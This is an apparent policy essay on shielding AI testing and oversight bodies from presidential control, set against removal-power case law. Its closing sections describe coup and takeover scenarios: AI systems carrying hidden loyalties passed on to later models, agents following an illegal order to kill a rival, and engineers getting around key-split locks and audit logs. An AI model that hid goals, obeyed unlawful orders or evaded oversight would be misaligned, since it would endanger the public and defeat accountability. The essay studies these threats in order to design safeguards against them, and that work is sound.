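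| Location | What it could do | Who could dismiss its leaders | How a president could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Test, audit and report | Congress | Refuse it access to a government project |
| Courts | Block a release or halt an illegal program | Congress, by impeachment | Never bring a case |
| Chartered corporation | Research, or even build AI | Depends on who appoints the directors | Take over its board or cut off its money |
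| Private verifiers | Test models and audit developers | Their owners or directors | Ignore their findings or revoke their licenses |
| Treaty body | Inspect what the US has agreed to open | Member countries | Refuse an inspection or withdraw |

### An audit office in Congress

The obvious model is Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend candidates, but has no statutory power to dismiss them. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

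An AI office built this way could hire engineers, test models and report the results, but *Bowsher v. Synar* would stop it from licensing models. The 1985 law in that case set yearly limits on the federal deficit and had the comptroller general specify the spending cuts needed to meet them. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement 7–2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an official whom Congress can remove is under Congress's control. Once Congress has passed a law, he wrote, it can control how officials carry out the law only by passing another one.

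Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress had never removed a comptroller general and could hardly do so against a president's wishes. The majority thought it was enough that Congress had the power to remove one. An automatic ban on any model that failed the AI office's tests would have the same flaw.

Under the 1985 law, if the Court rejected the comptroller general's role, Congress itself would vote on the cuts under accelerated rules. An AI statute could similarly require that when a model fails a test, Congress vote within days on a bill blocking it, though the president could still veto the bill.

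Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the office could at least investigate. Congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that a commission with members appointed this way could not write binding rules or sue violators, but could gather and publish information, since Congress could give that work to one of its own committees.

Under *Buckley*, Congress could also appoint the head of the AI office without involving the president. It already does this at the Congressional Budget Office, where the leaders of the two houses appoint the director and either house can remove them. That method is safer than the GAO's, which involves the president. In May 2025 Trump fired Carla Hayden, the librarian of Congress, a job the president fills even though the library mainly serves Congress.

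It is less clear whether Congress can protect investigators inside the executive branch. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board mostly does investigative work. *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the D.C. Circuit was waiting for *Slaughter* before hearing a case brought by two members Trump had fired. The dispute was still before the court in November 2026 (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). That month a D.C. Circuit panel also considered removals at two obscure boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). Putting an AI testing office in Congress would avoid much of this uncertainty.

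#### Getting access

Congress could require AI companies to submit models to the office and could subpoena those that refused. The Justice Department normally handles contempt prosecutions, and a president could tell it not to act. The Senate can instead ask a judge to enforce its subpoena against a private company.

That procedure does not cover federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf, so an AGI project inside the government would be much harder to inspect. The GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the comptroller general's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, because neither the comptroller general nor Congress had suffered the kind of injury required to sue. The GAO did not appeal.

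Congress has better leverage if the project's funding expires regularly, as in the example statute. Members could refuse to renew the funding until the office had tested the latest model. Congress would make that decision itself by passing a law, so *Bowsher* would not apply.

The office would also depend on Congress for its survival. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from 1972, under a governing board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. It closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority stopped funding it. A president with loyal majorities in both houses might be able to silence an AI office by having Congress cut its funding, without firing anyone.

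### Courts

Federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment. That makes them an attractive check on an administration that might block a model to punish its developer.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

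The main benefit of a court-order rule is that officials would have to produce evidence. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, it never publicly explained the danger. Under the rule, a judge could have examined the evidence in private and heard the company's reply. But a president could keep using export controls instead unless Congress prevented it.

#### Speed and proof

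Courts can act quickly when a case demands it, despite the objection that they are too slow. In March 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge barred publication almost at once and issued a longer injunction about two weeks later. But that September a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A court order would be equally useless once a developer had published a model's weights, so the rule would work only if developers had to warn the government well before release.

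Congress could also let the executive branch act first and seek a court's approval afterward, as it has for foreign intelligence surveillance. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could let the commerce secretary stop a release at once, with the order lapsing after a week unless a judge upheld it.

The surveillance court's record is a reason for caution about secret hearings. From 1979 through 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although the government sometimes revised an application to satisfy a judge. The court usually heard only from the government. In an AI case the developer could respond to the government's arguments, at least if the government had to share its evidence with the developer's lawyers.

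The standard of proof is a more serious weakness. Let *p* be the probability that a release causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of delaying the release. Delay is worthwhile if *pL* > *C*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a probability just above 0.1 percent is enough. A judge told to look for an "imminent" catastrophe would probably demand a much higher probability, and might reject a case about a weapon that someone could build with the model's help a year later. Congress could instead specify how likely and how severe a harm must be, though evaluators may not be able to estimate such small probabilities reliably.

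#### When the president wants the release

Requiring a court order to block a model restrains a president who wants to block one, but not a president who wants a dangerous model released, because the government would then never ask for an order. Roberts repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" against people who break the law.

For a government AGI project, Congress would need a different rule, perhaps one requiring a judge's permission before each major training run. That permission would resemble a search warrant. But federal courts normally decide disputes between opposing sides, and they might see routine approval of training runs as executive work.

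Congress could let an AI court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in every case. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to do this in important cases. The president could not fire the AI court's lawyers but might try to revoke their clearances. A project that started training without permission would also never come before the court.

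### Chartered corporations and nonprofits

Congress sometimes charters a corporation by passing a law. In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists as federally chartered bodies that do not necessarily have executive power. Supporters of an independent AGI project might hope Congress would give it a similar charter.

#### The US Institute of Peace

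Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an "independent nonprofit corporation" to study and teach ways of resolving conflicts. It had many of the safeguards that an AGI corporation might want. According to the opinion in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, available on FindLaw, the institute asked Congress for money directly, kept what it didn't spend, and had an endowment of $25 million. It had 15 voting directors. The secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University served because of their positions, and the US president appointed the other 12 with the Senate's consent. No more than eight directors could belong to the same political party.

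The statute let the president dismiss appointed directors for reasons such as malfeasance, or on the recommendation of eight directors or of the responsible congressional committees. In March 2025 Trump fired the appointed directors without using any of these procedures. The three remaining directors replaced the Institute's president. On March 17 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a new White House cost-cutting office, forced their way into the headquarters with help from law enforcement officers.

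Five of the fired directors sued. On May 19 Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the firings and everything that followed were void. She found that the Institute was part of the federal government but not the executive branch, because it worked as a think tank and exercised no governmental power. By then the Institute had only four or five employees left at headquarters, and its new leadership had transferred its building to another agency without payment.

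On June 27, in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Howell's ruling. They agreed with her that the Institute was part of the government, but thought it probably exercised substantial executive power. It had brought Israelis and Palestinians together to discuss Gaza, and the Philippine government had asked it to help arrange ceasefires with a rebel group. The judges considered this foreign policy, which went beyond the "investigative and informative" work that *Buckley* allowed.

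In November 2025 the court refused to lift part of the suspension, according to Mealey's *Partial Vacatur Of Stay Pending Appeal In Peace Nonprofit Workers’ Suit Denied* (2025). The next month the State Department put Trump's name on the building.

After *Slaughter*, the Institute's directors could still keep their protection if Howell is right that it has no governmental power, but they could not if the appeals judges are right that peace talks are an executive function, even if little power is involved.

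#### An AGI corporation

The appeals judges relied on a three-part test that would cover most versions of a government AGI corporation. A corporation belongs to the government for constitutional purposes if the government:

1. creates it by a special law,
2. does so to advance governmental objectives, and
3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A corporation that developed AGI for national defense under a board chosen by the president would meet all three conditions. Since the judges regarded quiet talks between foreign factions as an exercise of executive power, they would very probably view running a system that could plan cyberattacks the same way.

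A corporation would fail the third condition only if Congress let someone else choose most of its directors. Congress did this in 1962 with Comsat, which built the first commercial satellite communications system. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, and shareholders elected the rest. An AGI corporation organized like Comsat would be much better protected from the president, but its private owners would control the AGI. The corporation also could not use government powers, such as ordering a company to hand over its computers.

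An AGI corporation with a private majority would still need money and chips. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting's 1967 charter said that it was not a government agency. Trump tried to remove three of its directors in April 2025, and it sued. That July, at his request, Congress canceled two years of its funding, about $1.1 billion, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. An AGI corporation would be even more vulnerable to political pressure if it relied on federal computers, secrets or contracts.

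The Institute of Peace had another weakness that a drafter could avoid. Two cabinet secretaries and a military official sat on its board, so people under the president's command were in place to take over when the other members left. At an AGI corporation, directors like these could copy the model's weights to government computers within hours. A ruling like Howell's, which took two months, would not recover the copies.

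#### A separate board that controls dismissals

Congress can also make an official harder to fire by giving that decision to people who don't run the agency. The Voice of America, a government broadcaster, belongs to the US Agency for Global Media, but only the International Broadcasting Advisory Board can approve hiring or firing the broadcaster's director. The effect is similar to moving the director outside the executive branch, although the agency and the board are both still part of it.

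In November 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Agency for Global Media could not fire Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. The judges considered this requirement constitutional because the president controls the board and the board controls the director. Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026) points out the odd result that nobody can fire Abramowitz, because Trump removed six of the board's seven members in 2025 and left it without a quorum.

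A chief AI tester with the same protection would become harder to fire if a president purged the board above, because the Senate would have to confirm new members before anyone could dismiss the tester. But an official who keeps the job may be able to do little without staff. In March 2025 the administration put nearly all of Voice of America's employees on leave, and Abramowitz could not keep the broadcaster on the air. Reason expects the government to seek further review, and the Supreme Court may well find that a board that cannot act is a poor substitute for presidential control.

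### Private verifiers

A third-party verifier is a private body, accredited or licensed by the government, that tests AI models or audits their developers. Before *Slaughter*, supporters of this approach emphasized that private firms can pay more than the civil service for scarce engineers and can change their tests without years of rulemaking. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling adds a stronger reason, which is that a president cannot fire a verifier's managers.

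Government would still influence the auditors when it granted or reviewed their licenses, but it would not direct their daily work. Congress could make licenses last for many years and require a formal procedure before an official revoked one. Wilf-Townsend does not expect or want complete independence, because AI is too important to leave without public control. Independent tests would also help outsiders judge a president's secret claim that a model is too dangerous to release, or an unusual favor to an allied company.

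In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes separating the measurement of AI risk from decisions about it. Competing private organizations would test models against risk thresholds set by Congress or regulators, and report to the Commerce Department's CAISI. Elected officials would then decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about a model that exceeds it. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organizations, so he has an interest in their success.

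A weakness of his plan is that if CAISI decides which organizations keep their accreditation, the commerce secretary can order it to drop one that reports unwelcome results. Competition among the organizations makes this threat worse, because the others will notice when one is dropped. Congress could write the grounds for revocation into the statute and let the organization appeal to a court, or it could accept accreditation from several states as well as from CAISI.

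#### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors can also lose their independence to the companies they audit. Credit rating agencies were paid by the firms that sold mortgage securities, and they gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. The best experimental evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Large polluters in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

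The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when about 59 percent did. They often reported readings just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, and the worst polluters cut the most.

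The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Its results are still a good reason not to let AI developers choose their own auditors. An AI law could charge every developer a fee, assign auditors by lottery and pay a second team to repeat some tests. The second team would need the same access to the model, which developers may resist for security reasons.

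Measuring smoke is much easier than testing a general-purpose model, whose dangerous abilities may depend on how someone prompts it. The Gujarat regulator could also close or penalize a plant, and honest AI audits would probably change developers' behavior less if nobody acted on them.

#### Limits on delegation

Congress cannot solve that problem by letting the auditors block models. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may not exercise government power without enough official supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for everyone else. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company calculates what carriers must pay, because the company only advises and the FCC decides.

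Lower courts also take the doctrine seriously. The Federal Aviation Administration argued that it need not review an employer's finding that a worker refused a drug test, a finding that can end the worker's right to fly. According to Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, the D.C. Circuit rejected that position partly because it would let a private employer decide who could fly under federal law without government review.

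The regulation of horse racing is a closer comparison to AI auditing. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety rules for racetracks, subject to limited FTC review. An appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and several appeals courts then accepted the rulemaking arrangement. After *Slaughter*, the president in effect controls the FTC's review.

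AI auditors face the same trade-off. If officials can overrule an auditor's decision, a president can too, but if they can't, a court may find the decision unconstitutional. Auditors are legally safest if they publish findings and leave any orders to someone else.

#### Findings that an administration ignores

A reply printed below Freedman's article asks what would make an administration honor a measurement it dislikes. Freedman answers that findings would be a public resource. If Washington did nothing about a failed test, states could act on it, and Congress and voters would know.

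Congress could go further by giving audit findings consequences that don't depend on the executive. It could let people harmed by a model use a failed audit as evidence of negligence, and it could require developers to carry insurance, with premiums that would rise after a bad audit. Private lawsuits come after the harm, so they would help least against a catastrophe, but a developer might delay a release to avoid being sued.

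Audits, liability and insurance would not work well for an AGI project run by the government. The auditors would need clearances, their findings would be secret, and a president could end their contract. The government can also limit its own liability for damages and does not need to buy insurance.

#### State audit laws

States can require audits without relying on the president. Wilf-Townsend reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Connecticut's new law sets up a pilot program in which state-approved organizations assess AI systems. Because developers sell nationally and have one set of safety practices, an audit done for Illinois could also inform people elsewhere.

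A president cannot fire state officials but can try to override state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump asked for the FTC's preemption statement, told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these lawsuits must rely on a federal law or constitutional rule that conflicts with the state law.

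Congress poses the greater threat because a federal statute can expressly override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The idea returned in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state laws for three years, and in the bill that Anthropic circulated. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called its bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If Congress replaced state audits with a weaker federal requirement, developers would lose a supervisor whom the president can't dismiss.

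States also have little power over a federal AGI project. The Constitution bars them from regulating the federal government directly, and in 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that singled out contractors at a federal nuclear site. A general audit law might cover a private contractor's commercial work, but a president could move the most advanced research inside the government.

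### A treaty body

No president alone could dismiss the leaders of an international inspectorate, but the president would still direct the US vote and could put pressure on other members. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, after the US hinted that it might withhold its dues.

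Inspectors also need permission to enter. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and a president would almost certainly demand the same right for an AGI project. A treaty without that exception would be a stronger check, since other governments could treat a refusal as a violation and respond. But it would need approval from two-thirds of the senators present, and US courts might not enforce it unless Congress also passed a statute.

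A president could try to leave the treaty. In 2020 the first Trump administration announced US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. It did not give Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations. Congress could copy a 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but no court has decided whether that law binds a president.

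## When AI systems replace the officials who can refuse

Congress and the courts can do little about an order they never hear of, but a president still needs people to carry it out. Those people can delay, leak, resign or refuse. The president can fire them, but must then find others willing to do the work. *Slaughter* left this practical check in place, because it never depended on protection from removal. But the check would weaken if AI systems did the government's work, because a president would then need far fewer willing officials.

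### How refusal has worked

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave Internal Revenue Service commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of several hundred people who worked for or gave money to George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent. Dean wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and gave it to congressional investigators the next year. Nixon could have fired Walters and Shultz at will, but doing so weeks before the election would have risked exposing the plan.

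In January 2021 a threat of mass resignation had a similar effect. Trump was considering replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official willing to support his claims of election fraud. At a White House meeting on January 3, senior department officials told Trump they would resign if he appointed Clark and that many others would follow. Trump kept Rosen. He had the power to appoint Clark, but Clark would have had few senior officials left to carry out his instructions.

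The more people an order requires, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or leak it. Suppose an order needs *n* people, and each has an independent probability *r* of refusing or leaking it. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 2 percent, that is about 10 percent for five people and 64 percent for 50. These figures are only an illustration, because real officials influence one another and presidents try to choose people who will comply. Copies of one AI model, however, will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so 50 copies may be hardly more likely to object than one.

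In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list scandals that became public because someone inside the government spoke up, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. They expect agencies to design AI systems to keep secrets, which could lead officials to give those systems their most controversial work.

### The unitary artificial executive

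No president can personally supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could remove this limit on presidential control, even with 2025 technology. He has since joined the technical staff of Anthropic, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

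The first step is monitoring employees. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge from employees' weekly reports whether their work was essential. Similar tools could search every memo and message for signs of dissent.

The White House could then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check whether each draft decision matched the president's priorities. Rozenshtein estimates that even a well-informed president can follow only 20 or 30 issues closely, but the model could produce a presidential "opinion" on any issue, such as a rule on wetlands permits. The president would check a sample of its answers to keep it accurate.

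Monitoring would also make the threat of removal more effective. In the earlier model of the fear of dismissal, *q* for an official who quietly delays an order is the probability that a superior notices times the probability that the superior then fires the official. If those probabilities are 5 percent and 50 percent, *q* is 2.5 percent. If monitoring raised the probability of noticing to 90 percent, *q* would rise to 45 percent without any change in the law.

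Rozenshtein describes four other mechanisms, which would expand what presidents can do: near-permanent emergency powers, enforcement of every law against every violator, personalized mass propaganda, and secret military systems too fast and opaque for anyone to oversee.

Rozenshtein presents AI control of the bureaucracy as the logical, if absurd, result of the Supreme Court's reasoning. If officials should answer to the president because the whole country elects the president, an AI system that applies the president's preferences to every decision looks like perfect accountability. But when the president has never considered a question, the system's output is only a guess at the president's view. Whoever chose its training data and instructions could pass off their own views as the president's, so the system might centralize power without giving all of it to the president.

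#### Rozenshtein's remedies

Rozenshtein is less confident about solutions. Congress could require its own approval before the executive branch uses highly capable AI, end emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, and require explanations and human review for critical decisions. Other proposals include an inspector general for AI, more technical expertise in Congress and the courts, audits of AI contractors, and AI designed to follow the law.

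Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president could veto such laws, interpret them narrowly or use secrecy to avoid them, and that human reviewers might approve whatever the system recommended. A president could also fire the inspector general.

His most ambitious proposal is that judges and scholars reconsider the unitary executive theory, because bureaucratic friction, a defect under that theory, may protect the country from tyranny. Eight months later, the Supreme Court adopted the theory more fully in *Slaughter*.

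### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Such AI could make many of them unnecessary.

The most direct way for a leader to get around officials who can refuse orders is to replace them with AI systems that obey one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military trains AI-controlled robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. A leader wouldn't need to automate the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

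A leader could also keep the systems' loyalty secret. Someone who controlled the AI that designs new models could have it hide a loyalty in them, and those models could pass it on to later ones, eventually including models the military uses. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect.

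Exclusive access to the best AI would reduce a president's need for cooperation even if officials kept their jobs. A president might demand an unrestricted model on national security grounds, then use it to plan a campaign against opponents, find legal loopholes or break into military systems. The president could leave out advisers whose help would once have been necessary.

These are scenarios, so they show how a coup could happen but not how likely it is. One of them is a warning for anyone who wants to protect an AGI project from the president. In it, the government puts a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge of all frontier AI development. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems loyal to him, hides the same loyalty in the military's robots, and uses the robots to surround the White House.

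In that situation, the president's power to fire the project's head would be a safeguard, provided the president used it before the robots were in service. Protecting a single head from removal would increase the danger. Forethought advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants legislative committees and courts to help oversee any project that goes ahead.

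### Replacements for human refusal

Engineers and lawmakers could try to build refusal into the systems that replace officials. Each method still leaves someone able to switch it off.

| Safeguard | Who could defeat it | Could the president have that person fired? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model refuses unlawful orders | The company, or an agency that changes supplier | Only the agency's officials |
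| A government project's model refuses them | The project's head | Yes |
| Several executive officials must approve | The officials, by giving in | Yes |
| A judge must also approve | Engineers who bypass the lock | Often, through their superiors |
| The agency keeps a log | The agency's head | Yes |
| Congress receives a copy of the log | The agency's head, by no longer sending it | Yes, but not the members of Congress who would notice |

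#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. It calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen." In one of its examples, set in 2032, a president orders a military team of AI agents to kill an election rival, an order that human officers would have had a legal duty to refuse. The agents take control of the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

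The threat of prison or a lawsuit may deter an official from breaking the law, but it would do little to deter an AI agent, which cannot be imprisoned or sued. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents to pass a test of legal compliance before the government used them in high-risk roles.

Current models can read statutes and court rulings, so engineers no longer need to translate each law into code. Deciding whose interpretation the model should follow is harder. Under Executive Order 14215, the attorney general's legal opinions bind executive branch employees. If engineers applied that rule to an AI system, the system might search opposition politicians' messages as soon as the attorney general declared the search legal. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring government AI to put court rulings above executive opinions and to refuse certain acts, such as domestic surveillance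 without a warrant.

A model has no job or pension to lose, so it is harder for a president to intimidate than an official is. But the president could have engineers replace it with a more obedient version without a Senate vote. Forethought notes that any further training could produce a model that ignores its original rules.

A private developer might refuse to make the change. The president cannot fire its managers, but that protection is limited. In its dispute with the Defense Department over "any lawful use" terms, Anthropic could refuse the terms but could not keep its restricted models in military use. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a judge in San Francisco found one of the department's two supply chain designations unlawful in August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1 in September, according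 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In June 2026 Trump made the administration's position general policy with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memo requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Suppliers also need government approval to disable or modify a system the military depends on, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports. Suppliers keep some bargaining power if their models are good enough. The memo allows a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

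The government can reasonably argue that a contractor should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. The memo also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In theory, AI that refused only illegal orders would still allow every lawful use. But the memo makes the military chain of command accountable for how the armed forces use AI, and the president heads that chain.

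Congress could bar agencies from buying AI for policing, surveillance or combat unless the AI passed a test of legal compliance. A testing office controlled by Congress could publish the results, but under *Bowsher* it probably could not decide which models an agency may use, so an official the president can fire would make that decision.

#### Approval by several people

Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only after several people approve, that bigger changes of objective should need more approvals, and that a court should perhaps be able to veto unlawful orders. The same rules could apply to anyone who wants to use a model without its safeguards.

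The US military uses two-person rules for nuclear weapons, but they mainly prevent unauthorized use by subordinates. A president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. An approval rule for AI would restrain a president only if it covered the president's own orders.

Engineers could enforce such a rule by dividing a cryptographic key among seven people, so that any five could unlock the model but four could not. If all seven worked in the executive branch, a president could fire and replace the three who refused. If the keyholders did not need Senate confirmation, this would be even faster than replacing members of the AGI board.

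A president could not fire a judge who held a required key. Judges already approve search warrants, so Congress could more safely have them hold keys for surveillance of particular people than for military operations. But computers have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and engineers with access to those computers might copy the weights and run the model without the judge's key. The president would then need a few engineers to cooperate instead of the judge.

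The project's staff would therefore still need ways to object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a representative argue on behalf of anonymous dissenters and that the project be required to resolve their concerns. Whistleblower law could also protect staff who reasonably believed a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. These protections would do little once AI had replaced most of the staff, so Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over development even after they become replaceable.

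#### Logs for Congress or the courts

A log could record who gave each order, which model received it and what the model did. Each entry could include a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old entry would also have to alter every later code. An outside copy of the log would expose the change. Forethought also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several places, which would let an inspector check whether someone had replaced a law-following model.

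O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI systems could update congressional committees in real time, comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders, or report abuses to Congress. Nobody has shown that such systems would work reliably.

The head of an AI agency could order engineers to stop sending the log, and a president could fire a head who refused to give that order. The Justice Department might argue that the records were secret or that Congress had no right to receive them continuously. But a committee that expected hourly updates would know within an hour that they had stopped.

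Logging an operation would not stop it, because an AI system could finish searching thousands of accounts before a judge read the first entry. Congress could require a delay of a day or two before sensitive but non-urgent uses, to give a court time to act. Congress would also have to protect the log from foreign spies, and from a White House that might use it to identify employees who had objected.

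### Resistance to lawful orders

Officials can also thwart decisions a president is entitled to make. Trump announced in December 2018 that US troops would leave Syria, and later agreed to keep a few hundred there. In November 2020 his departing envoy, James Jeffrey, said that officials had been "playing shell games" to hide from their leaders how many troops remained. Whether or not withdrawal was wise, the decision belonged to the elected president, so supporters of presidential control could reasonably see AI that carries out lawful orders as an improvement.

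Humans also can't be relied on to refuse. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, and the public did not learn of it until November 1969. AI that reliably refused to fire on civilians would have done better than those soldiers.

Law-following AI could in principle separate the two kinds of resistance by carrying out a lawful withdrawal and refusing an illegal search. But some dangerous orders are legal. A president might have AI look for minor violations by political opponents and enforce the law only against them. Courts sometimes block selective prosecution, but it is hard to prove. A human official might refuse to take part because it was wrong, whereas AI trained only to obey the law might continue unless a court had clearly forbidden it.

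Congress could instead reserve certain jobs for people. Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens within the country, which would leave the response to any domestic uprising to human soldiers. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues are skeptical of broad bans on government AI, because such bans would make public services less efficient and people may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. A ban limited to domestic armed force would avoid most of those problems. A president could ignore the ban, but armed robots on American streets would be much harder to hide than a change to a model's training.

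### AI for Congress, courts and inspectors

AI could also make presidents easier to oversee. A committee with ten employees could use it to read millions of log entries. Judges could check the government's technical claims instead of deferring to its experts, and whistleblowers could use AI tools to contact inspectors anonymously. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest that AI might help Congress quickly negotiate and draft a bipartisan response to an abuse.

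They still expect the executive branch to gain more unless policy changes, because it has more work for AI to do and can act as one body, while Congress is divided by party. AI also does not give investigators a right to see records. More analysts would not have helped the comptroller general obtain the records of Cheney's energy task force in 2002.

In 2003, Senator Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance program but could not consult his staff. An AI system cleared for the same secrets could have explained the technology and the law to him. Congress would need to choose that system and run it on its own computers, because an administration that supplied it could also influence its answers.
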